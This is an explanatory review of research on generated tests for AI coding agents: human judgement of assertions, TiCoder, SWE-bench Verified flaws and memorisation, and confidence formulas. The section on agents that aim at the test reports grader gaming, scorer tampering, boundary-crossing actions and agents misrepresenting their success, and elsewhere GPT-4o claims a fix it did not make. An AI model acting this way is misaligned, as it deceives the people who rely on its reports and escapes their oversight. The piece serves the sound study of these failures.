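One possible cause of the contrast is that existing projects already have tests, while a new program has none until somebody writes them. An agent can run existing tests even if its prompt forbids new ones, so Chen and colleagues varied the number of new tests but didn't rule out testing altogether. Lin and colleagues went further by telling agents not to run any tests or project scripts, and by not installing the software that the projects need. On 200 repair tasks, the share solved by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 was on average only 1.25 percentage points lower than when they could run anything. Claude Code sometimes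 ran tests anyway. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright on 100 of the tasks, it solved 63 instead of 67. Even a loss of 4 points is far smaller than ARC's, so existing tests can't explain much of the contrast.

The amount of work probably matters more. When an agent fixes an existing project, nearly all of it already works, and the fix is often a few lines. Claude Code and Codex made a single edit on 54% to 66% of Lin and colleagues' tasks. An agent that builds a shop from scratch has to get every page and rule right, and each new feature can break an older one, so there are far more faults for tests to catch.

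If this were the whole explanation, running code should help more with larger repairs, but Lin and colleagues found no such pattern. On the 13 tasks where the official fix changed at least four places in the code, Claude Code solved six without running code and three with it. Thirteen tasks are too few to prove anything, and even these repairs are small compared with building a new application.

ARC also enforces its tests, whereas Chen and colleagues only asked the model for a test file, so it could print a few values and finish. But enforcement doesn't seem to be essential. In the TDDev study, Sonnet gained the most, 23.7 points, on the agent-controlled schedule, where it chose to run the tests about seven times per application.

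Those runs gave Sonnet information it would not otherwise have had. A repair agent can already call a Python function from the command line and print the result, so saving the same call in a test file adds little. A web page is harder to check that way, and the plain agent in the TDDev study had no browser tester.

The information also has to be correct. When Qwen3.5 tested its own programs, the three schedules changed its score by −4.4 to +4.8 points. It often reported a fault in the program when it had just failed to operate the page, and in one case it repeated this mistake through all five repair rounds. When Sonnet did the testing and Qwen3.5 still wrote the code, scores rose by 6.8 to 9.4 points, though only one of the three gains was statistically significant.

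TDDev's repair loop also had the advantage of tests written by people. Repair agents usually write their own, and these are often wrong. In *REAgent* (2026), only 13% of the tests that models wrote for repair tasks from a simple prompt were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug and passed after the official fix. Weak tests are a problem too, because an agent has no reason to keep working once its tests pass on a faulty fix. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that agents failed both with and without running code. Where agents had checked their fixes on these tasks, their own checks had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex.

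Better tests seem to help with repair, though usually not by much. In *ReProAgent* (2026), supplying tests that reproduce the bug raised one agent's total from 317 to 327 of 500 tasks and another's from 188 to 201. Differences of that size could be due to chance. The agent in *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which uses such tests to diagnose what happens inside the program as it runs, solved 2.0 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than mini-SWE-agent, at nearly twice the cost. It also scored higher in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, so chance is a less likely explanation.

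The largest gain comes from *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), which used harder repair tasks. Every version of its system wrote and ran tests, but the share of tasks solved rose from 61% to 68% with an explicit step for reasoning about the code during testing. In that step, the model works out the inputs and expected outputs before it writes the tests.

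## How well programmers judge generated assertions

Generated tests can be weak or wrong, so one safeguard is to have a person approve them. TDDev, for example, lets users correct its tests before the agent writes any code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that approving even a few tests can make generated programs considerably more accurate. Both depend on people being able to tell good tests from bad ones.

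### An assertion that checks one case out of two

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied *postconditions*. These are assertions that should hold every time a function finishes, whatever the input. Their opening example is a function that takes a list of numbers and should return True if any two of them are closer together than a given threshold. With the variables renamed, the postcondition is:

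```
assert (not answer) or any(
    abs(a - b) < threshold
    for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The assertion passes if the function returns False or if the list contains two different numbers closer together than the threshold. A function that returns False for every list would pass, even though the assertion sounds like the rule, because Python never checks the list once the first condition is met. For the numbers 1.0 and 1.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the correct result is True, but a function that returns False passes.

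The assertion's second error is in `a != b`, which is meant to stop it from comparing a number with itself but compares values instead of positions. If the list is 3.0 and 3.0, the two numbers are zero apart and the right answer is True. The assertion skips the pair because the values are equal, finds no other pair, and fails a correct function. The assertion can therefore both miss faults and raise false alarms.

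### 86 programmers and 26 functions

Kaufman and colleagues call an assertion correct if it never fails on a result that fits the function's description. A correct assertion can still check very little, so participants rated its completeness separately. (Barr and colleagues, in their survey of test oracles, use "complete" for almost the opposite property, never rejecting right behaviour.)

The assertions came from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote postconditions for short Python functions. Kaufman and colleagues looked for functions with at least one correct and one logically wrong postcondition, and excluded assertions that were trivial or very long. This left 26 functions, each with one correct and one wrong assertion.

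Two-thirds of the 86 participants were professional developers. Each judged ten assertions, with the function's code and description in view, and assumed that the code was right. They recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly.

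Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 80 are correct. At these rates, a reviewer would approve about 59 correct assertions and 10 incorrect ones. The share of incorrect assertions would fall from 20% to about 15%, but the reviewer would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

The results varied a lot between functions. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion keeps repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it expects [1, 1] when the right answer is [1]. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognized the correct assertion. For the function in the opening example, 18% noticed the error and 77% recognized the correct assertion. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% noticed the error but only 18% recognized the correct assertion.

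Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud over five of the functions to find out how people reached these judgements. Participants often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well when a clause is missing, such as a check that all the inputs are whole numbers, but is less useful when every clause is present and one is subtly wrong. Participants looked for an input that would break an assertion mostly when they already suspected the assertion was wrong. In the main experiment, those who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

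Participants were somewhat better than chance at judging how much a correct assertion checks. Their completeness ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the number of faulty programs the assertion could detect, so a reviewer's rating is a poor guide to whether a single assertion leaves out half the rule.

Current models probably make fewer mistakes than the old models that wrote these assertions, but the remaining mistakes may be subtler and so no easier to find. Reviewers may also be less alert when wrong assertions are rarer than in the experiment, where about half were wrong.

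### Comments that explain the assertion

Models often add a plain-English comment to the code they write. Kaufman and colleagues predicted that such comments would help, so they showed each assertion with no comment or with one of four kinds: accurate, stricter than the assertion, looser than it, or stricter in some ways and looser in others. For the function that finds common elements, for instance, the looser comment left out the rule against repeats.

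Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy. This makes sense for incorrect assertions, because an exact comment describes the same wrong condition, and the reader still has to notice that it differs from the requirement.

Looser comments seem to have misled participants, who judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with a looser comment and 62.7% with no comment. However, only the difference between looser and exact comments was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Participants were also more confident with looser comments, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99 without any. The evidence for lower accuracy is fairly weak, since the researchers compared several kinds of comment, but a model might easily write this kind of comment, a plausible summary that omits a condition.

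Checked comments may work better. In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) had a model write a C program together with assertions about it. A verification tool then tried to prove each assertion for a version of the program with limits on things like loop repetitions, and only the proved assertions became comments. In a study, these comments seemed to help crowdworkers answer questions about the code faster and more accurately. But the comments describe what the code does, which may not be what the customer wanted.

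### TiCoder: asking about one case at a time

TiCoder gives people an easier question. It shows the user one input with one output, and the user says whether the program should behave that way. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the method:

1. The user describes a function, and a model writes many versions of it and many tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
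3. It shows the user the test that divides the versions most evenly.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", for inputs that make no sense, such as the square root of −4.
5. TiCoder removes the versions that contradict the answer, then asks another question or shows the remaining versions.

If *p* versions pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

Suppose a model writes ten versions of the shop's `shipping_cost`, six with `>` and four with `>=`. All ten give free shipping at 60 euros, so a test at 60 scores 0. The test `shipping_cost(50) == 0` passes on four versions and fails on six, so it scores 0.67 and TiCoder asks the owner about it. If she says no, TiCoder discards the four versions with `>=`, which settles what "over 50" means even if she never noticed that it was ambiguous.

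If the model had misread the rule in all ten versions, the test at 50 would score 0 as well, and TiCoder would probably not show it to the user. The method finds ambiguities only where the model's versions differ.

Fifteen people tried it on three short Python exercises. For each exercise, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say whether the assistant had returned a correct program and, if so, which. Each did this in three ways: with all five programs and no tests, after judging two tests as right or wrong, and after supplying the expected outputs for two tests.

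| Measure | No tests | Judging two tests | Supplying two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 40 | 84 | 64 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging tests doubled the share of correct answers, and the difference is statistically significant. The gain from supplying outputs and the differences in time are not. Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers to the tests left only three or four. That alone would improve a random guess only slightly, so it can't explain most of the gain. (Lahiri, who worked on both papers, later described the participants as 15 professional developers, but the original study lists nine of them as academics.)

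People still made mistakes. One exercise was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 as the expected output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some people might also have approved a test with 3 as the expected output. On another exercise, everyone who saw a test with a wrong output rejected it, but only about five people saw each test.

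If a user answers wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct version. Users have to reject tests fairly often. In the first version of the work, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test shown matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the exercises in one collection and 73% in another.

To test the method on 591 exercises, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. In one collection, GPT-4 Turbo's top-ranked program was right for 69.8% of exercises before any answers, 80.7% after one yes-or-no answer, and 83.1% after five. Across all the models and both collections, five answers added about 26 percentage points on average, or about 33 if the simulated user also corrected wrong outputs. (The abstract gives a gain of about 46 points, which doesn't match the paper's own table.) Supplying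 outputs improved results for the simulated user but worsened them for the real participants, because only the real participants made mistakes.

### One case or every case

A general condition for the shop might be:

```
assert cost > 0 or total > 50
```

This means that if shipping is free, the total must be over 50 euros. The condition is correct, but it checks nothing when the shop charges for shipping, so a shop that never ships free would pass. To notice that, the owner has to work out how the condition applies to each kind of order. She can judge the test "a 60-euro order ships free" just by knowing what she wants, and a shop that never ships free would fail it.

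The drawback is that a concrete case checks only its own inputs. Approving the right results for orders of 50 and 60 euros doesn't rule out a shop that offers free shipping only at exactly 60 euros, whereas a good general condition would.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judgement on the same tasks. Some participants chose directly from a list of formal rules. Others accepted or rejected concrete examples on which the rules disagreed, and a tool called Pick worked out which rule fitted their answers. The rules were either patterns that describe permitted text or policies about who may open or change something. Each method had 50 participants per task, and the table shows the percentage who reached the right result.

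| Task | Choosing a rule | Judging examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strings with "b" in every even position | 22 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 84 |
| Valid calendar dates | 26 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 |
| Access to accounting documents | 40 | 70 |
| Access to student grades | 46 | 66 |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46 | 64 |

Judging examples gave better results on every task, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the seven (the first three tasks and the accounting documents). On the dates task, none of the rules was right, so participants had to reject them all. People who chose rules directly made mistakes even when they knew the notation. Of the 13 who regularly used such text patterns, none got both the first task and the dates task right.

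A mistaken answer also does less harm in Pick than in TiCoder, because Pick normally removes a rule only after two answers against it. Even so, between 16% and 42% of the people who judged examples ended up with a wrong result. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries, partly because a user might have to check a long table of results against the underlying data, which is harder than judging a small example.

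### Larger reviews and familiar products

Kaufman's participants judged ten assertions each, and TiCoder's users saw two tests per exercise. The nearest evidence on long reviews comes from an older study, *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012), which gave 30 students between 84 and 127 conditions each. A tool had inferred these conditions, not always correctly, from a program's behavior as it ran. The students had 35 or 60 minutes, or roughly 24 to 42 seconds per condition. Depending on the group and program, they misjudged on average 9% to 32% of the correct conditions and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones. The study didn't measure whether they got worse as they went on, and it provides little evidence about reviewing several hundred tests for a whole application.

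None of these studies had experts review tests for their own product. A shop owner, for example, knows whether a discount should count towards free shipping, which an outside programmer could not work out from the code. She may be much better than the participants at judging a case described in plain words, but unable to read a postcondition. TDDev's tests are closer to TiCoder's questions than to postconditions, but a browser test has several steps and may depend on data already in the shop, so it is harder to judge than a single function call.

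In practice, people may not look closely at agent-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50% of agent-written pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of those written by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of the agent-written pull requests that got a review were reviewed only by other agents. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so these figures may understate how much people check.

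*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers with little time check whether a changed test still contains an assertion and, when a pull request only adds tests, which part of the code those tests run. Both checks would help expose tests that verify little. They don't require the reviewer to work out an expected result, so they wouldn't catch a wrong one, such as the 0 in `shipping_cost(50) == 0`.

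## Programs that pass their tests without meeting the requirement

Reviewers overlook many weak and wrong tests, so some programs will pass every test and still not do what the customer asked. The experiments with mutants showed that a weak test can miss a fault. The answer may also have been in the model's training data. The program may then be correct, but passing the tests is little evidence of how well the model would do on a new task. An agent may also do whatever makes the tests pass instead of doing the task. Stronger tests expose more faults, but they don't stop a model from reproducing an answer from its training data, and they may not stop an agent that can interfere with the tests.

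### Changes that pass a project's own tests

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 212 changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects, including FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. Of these changes, 187 fixed a bug and 25 added a small function. The median fix was 4 lines long. For each change, a model received the old file and the developers' description of the change, and had one attempt to write the new code.

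The three models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, two small models from 2025 that run on a laptop. All three are weak by late-2026 standards.

Seven of the projects had test suites, which covered 157 of the changes. Two doctoral students also inspected every model-written change by hand, comparing it with the developers' version and tracing inputs that should trigger the bug. They worked independently and agreed on every verdict.

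Chong and colleagues' results imply that at least 64 of the 124 GPT-4o changes that passed the projects' tests were wrong, though they don't report the exact number. The students accepted only 60 of GPT-4o's changes to those seven projects, so at most 60 of the passing changes were right.

| Model | Passed the projects' tests | Judged right by hand | Passed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 60 | at least 64 (52%) |
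| Ministral3-14B | 84 | 30 | at least 54 (64%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77 | 43 | at least 34 (44%) |

FFmpeg had the largest gap between tests passed and changes accepted. All 56 of GPT-4o's FFmpeg changes that Chong and colleagues could test passed, but the students accepted only 10 of its 75 changes to the project.

The main reason is that a project's tests mostly check what already works. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing tests pass even on the unfixed code. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged on 15 of the 212 tasks, and in at least one case it told the user that it had fixed the bug. Other changes were incomplete. One memory leak needed repairs in two places, and GPT-4o made only one of them. A program that leaks memory can still return the right answers, so an ordinary assertion wouldn't reveal the leak.

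Newer models would get more of these changes right, and fewer wrong ones would pass, but the projects' tests would be no stronger. The tests caught at most 19 of GPT-4o's 83 wrong changes that compiled, and at most 38% of such changes from the other two models.

An easy precaution is to run the tests on the old program before changing it. If they already pass, passing again afterwards shows only that the change didn't break anything the tests cover.

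### SWE-bench Verified and remembered answers

In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, some of each task's tests must fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so an agent can't succeed by doing nothing. The agent doesn't see any of the tests. The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026).

But the developers had written those tests to check their own fix, and some of the tests rejected other correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability, and Chen and colleagues used it for their experiment with prompts. By early 2026 the highest score was 80.9%.

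OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were still faulty, and models had seen some of the answers.

To check the tests, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

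- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention. One test for the Python tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. It's as if the shop owner had asked for a shipping rule and then rejected any program whose function wasn't called `shipping_cost`.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems, and its tests check all three, but the task describes only one.
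- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These are mostly false alarms. The audit was also much more likely to find false alarms than missed faults, because it started from tasks that a model had failed. Tests that accept wrong programs would be easier to find among tasks that models had passed.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the others and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement.

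A model can pass faulty tests by using memorized details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests for the web framework Django require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, so a programmer who knew only the description would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

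OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 rounds. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description. GPT-5 had the answers, so for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models remembered or estimate how much of any model's score came from memory.

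A remembered fix usually does what the task requires, but it makes the score less reliable for predicting how the model will do on a program with no published answer, such as a new shop. Chong and colleagues looked for this effect in FFmpeg. GPT-4o got 7 of 45 changes right from before its training data ended, and 3 of 30 from after. The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to show much. Memory can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Five of the 16 sources that GPT-4o cited in their study were copies of code that still contained the bug.

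Memorization may also have affected Chen and colleagues' results. A model that has memorized the fix gains little from new tests, which could be one reason why writing more or fewer of them made so little difference. Memorization can't easily explain a difference between two prompts, though, since the tasks were the same.

The research organization Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, although Epoch AI has its own version with 484 of the tasks.

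OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. Automatic screening flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. Software engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

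This time the auditors also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review, which was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Agents that write weak tests may also be worse than people at noticing them, though the two reviews also assigned labels somewhat differently.

### Agents that aim at the test

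CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the logs of its agent evaluations and found examples of "solution contamination" and "grader gaming". In grader gaming, the agent targets whatever decides its score.

An agent in a repair loop is supposed to make the tests pass, so it's hard to say exactly when it starts doing so at the expense of the requirement. *TeleGen*'s repair agent replaced the dropdown menu that the browser tester couldn't operate. Few people would call that cheating, though the change helped the tester more than the customer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Someone has to judge the intent, and Efroni notes that both people and language models can be unreliable at this. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect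 when an agent uses one.

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

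| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Neighbouring models are harder to tell apart, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

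The 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash combines several kinds of behavior, of which tampering with the scorer is the closest to tampering with software tests. One published example, a storage clean-up that harmed another team's work, involved no test. The rate at which the model tampers with tests could therefore be much lower.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one of these, the agent's summary listed a set of tests as converted, although one was missing. A report that every test passed would still have been true, but the owner could have caught the omission by comparing the number of tests before and after the conversion.

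*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, which a language model sorted by kind. Only 45, or 1.2%, concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the 1.2% is a share of complaints, not of agents' runs. Tampering may also be underreported, because someone who reads only the final test results is unlikely to notice a changed test.

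UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the rates it finds as minimums because the model may miss some cases.

E2EDev and Vision2Web keep the tests hidden until the agent has finished, which makes it much harder for the agent to tailor its program to them. Hiding the tests is more difficult when the agent writes them itself. The agent sometimes has to change its tests for good reasons, so a changed test doesn't prove that it was cheating.

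### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A program can also pass good tests legitimately and still be something its maintainers would reject. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to assess whether maintainers would *merge* a change, meaning accept it into the project. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what they would require before merging a change.

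Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the grading of the first version, from June, and the current one largely keeps it. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that clears them all gets a weighted score for everything it does well. The checks go beyond running tests on the finished program:

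- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code.
- The change must stay within limits on its size and the files it touches.
- The project must still build and meet its formatting rules.
- A language model reads the code and judges it against the maintainer's written standards.

The check on the agent's own tests would catch empty ones, but it is only a minimum. The shop's 60-euro test would meet this minimum because it fails before there is a shipping rule, but it would miss a fault at 50 euros.

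FrontierCode also deals with the problem of the unmentioned function name in pylint. Where correct solutions can differ a lot, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This should prevent many false alarms, but the model could weaken a test while adapting it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and larger tasks, which come from 55% more projects. It also puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers unstated requirements that an agent could work out from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a request reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both.

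Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest so far. These scores aren't pass rates, and the share of solutions that cleared every blocker is probably higher. It can't be lower, because no solution can score above 100%.

All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower than on the previous version, 1.1, and the weaker ones lost the most. Opus 5.5 fell by 9 points and Kimi K3 by 26, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Some of the fall comes from having more blockers to clear. An agent with a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, would clear all ten 60% of the time, but all fourteen only 49% of the time. Since the tasks also became larger, the lower scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes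 from unstated requirements.

A pass rate shows whether the program did what the tests checked. FrontierCode adds some evidence about whether anyone could maintain the program afterwards and whether the agent noticed what the request left out, but its result depends on the opinions of more people.

OpenAI's engineers counted tests as faulty if they checked behaviour that the task didn't mention. Cognition deliberately adds thoroughness criteria for such behaviour, provided that a good programmer would have inferred it. Both positions are reasonable, but someone has to decide what a good programmer would infer. For example, ARC's ticket site accepted duplicate passports, and reviewers could disagree about whether a good programmer would have known to reject them.

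Some blockers don't concern the program's behaviour. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send every warning that a program prints through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer rejected the change because the lines of a warning could end up in different places if someone later altered the function. That's a sensible objection, though another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later.

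Cognition tests its graders by having each task's author try to get a wrong or incomplete solution accepted, then write a valid but unusual one to see whether it is rejected. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer errors of either kind. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

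Maintainers also merge faulty code. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers found a rare case that the accepted change handled wrongly. In one project, an agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

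## How much a passing generated test should raise confidence

When a generated test passes, the feature it checks is more likely to be correct, by an amount that depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the feature was correct before anyone ran the test, *s* the chance that a correct feature passes, and *m* the chance that a faulty one passes (the rate of missed faults).

Among many such features, a share p·s are right and pass, while a share (1 − p)·m are wrong and pass. The chance that a feature is right, given a pass, is therefore

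p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·m)

The same reasoning gives the chance that a fail verdict is a false alarm:

p·(1 − s) / (p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·(1 − m))

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A test with empty steps passes every program, so s and m are both 1, and the first formula gives back p. A pass raises confidence only if right programs pass more often than wrong ones, and it raises confidence more when the ratio of s to m is larger.

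### Working the formulas for a browser tester

TDDev's browser tester passed 15 of 20 working applications and none of the 20 broken ones, so the pass rate is about 0.75 for working software (s) and appears to be 0 for broken software (m). As an illustration, if 680 of an agent's 1,000 features (68%) are right, then at these rates 510 of them pass and 170 fail, and all 320 wrong features fail. Every pass is correct, but 170 of the 490 fail verdicts (35%) are false alarms.

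The share of fail verdicts that are false alarms grows as the program improves. If 95% of the features work, 83% of the fail verdicts are false alarms. Near the end of a repair loop, most failure reports may therefore be about features that already work.

The assumption that m is 0 is the weakest part of this calculation. A tester with miss rate m gets through 20 independent broken applications without a miss with probability (1 − m)²⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

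m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A tester that misses one fault in seven could still have produced TDDev's result. The limit also assumes 20 separate trials. If the broken applications contained only ten distinct faults, planted more than once, ten is the safer sample size, and the limit rises to 26%. The table shows the effect of each miss rate when p = 0.68 and s = 0.75.

| Miss rate | Features that pass and are right (% of passes) | False alarms (% of fails) |
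|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 35 |
| 14% | 92 | 38 |
| 26% | 86 | 42 |

Few studies of generated tests measure both s and m. In *QTestBench*, Terki, Innan and colleagues (2026) measured both for programs that run on quantum computers. They ran each set of generated tests on programs that the benchmark's own checker classed as right or wrong. One set, written by DeepSeek V3.2, checked that the required functions existed but never ran the program on the official inputs, so it passed programs with wrong results. Another, by GPT-5.4, allowed so little rounding error that it failed a correct human-written program.

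Their overall quality score multiplies the share of right programs accepted by the share of wrong programs rejected, and counts tests that can't run as zero. The best model scored 0.71 on one collection of tasks and 0.34 on the other. This score can't replace s and m. Tests that accept 34% of right programs and reject every wrong one score 0.34, and a pass from them proves the program is right. The score is the same for tests that accept every right program and reject 34% of wrong ones, but if p = 0.68, passing those raises confidence only to 76%.

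### Ten tests that share a misreading

An agent usually writes several tests for a feature. If each test independently misses a fault with probability *m*, a wrong feature passes all *k* tests with probability *mᵏ*. With *m* = 0.2, that is 4% for two tests and about one in ten million for ten.

Tests from one model are seldom independent. If the model has read "over 50 euros" as "50 or more", all ten tests may expect free shipping at 50 euros. Suppose that a fraction *c* of wrong features come from a misreading that the tests share, so that these features always pass, and that the tests miss the remaining faults independently. The chance that a wrong feature passes all k tests is then

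c + (1 − c)·mᵏ

The second term shrinks with each added test, but the total never falls below c. The table uses c = 0.1, m = 0.2 and, as before, p = 0.68, with the simplifying assumption that correct features always pass.

| Tests | Miss rate, independent (%) | Miss rate, shared misreadings (%) | Right given all pass, independent (%) | Right given all pass, shared misreadings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
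| 1 | 20 | 28 | 91.4 | 88.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 13.6 | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | over 99.99 | 95.5 |

After three tests, more tests of the same kind add almost no confidence. The value of 0.1 for c is only an example, because nobody seems to have measured c for whole applications. c can also come from something other than a misreading. For example, ten tests with baskets between 60 and 100 euros all miss a fault at 50 euros, even if every expected value is right.

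Real miss rates can be much higher than 20%. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment on coding before testing, tests written from the description missed about 75% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code missed about 86%. If confidence starts at 68% and we again assume no false alarms, a pass would raise it to 74% with tests from the description and to 71% with tests written after the code. The experiment used faults selected for being hard to detect, so these figures are too pessimistic for ordinary faults.

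### Choosing among programs by agreement

A model can write many programs for the same task as well as many tests. Some researchers have used the agreement between the two to pick a program, even though neither is reliable alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced the best-known method:

1. A model writes, say, 100 programs and a large number of tests.
2. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
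3. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.
4. It picks a program from the group with the highest score.

In an example from the CodeT paper, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests but is alone in its group, which scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the two programs that agree, although the third passed more tests.

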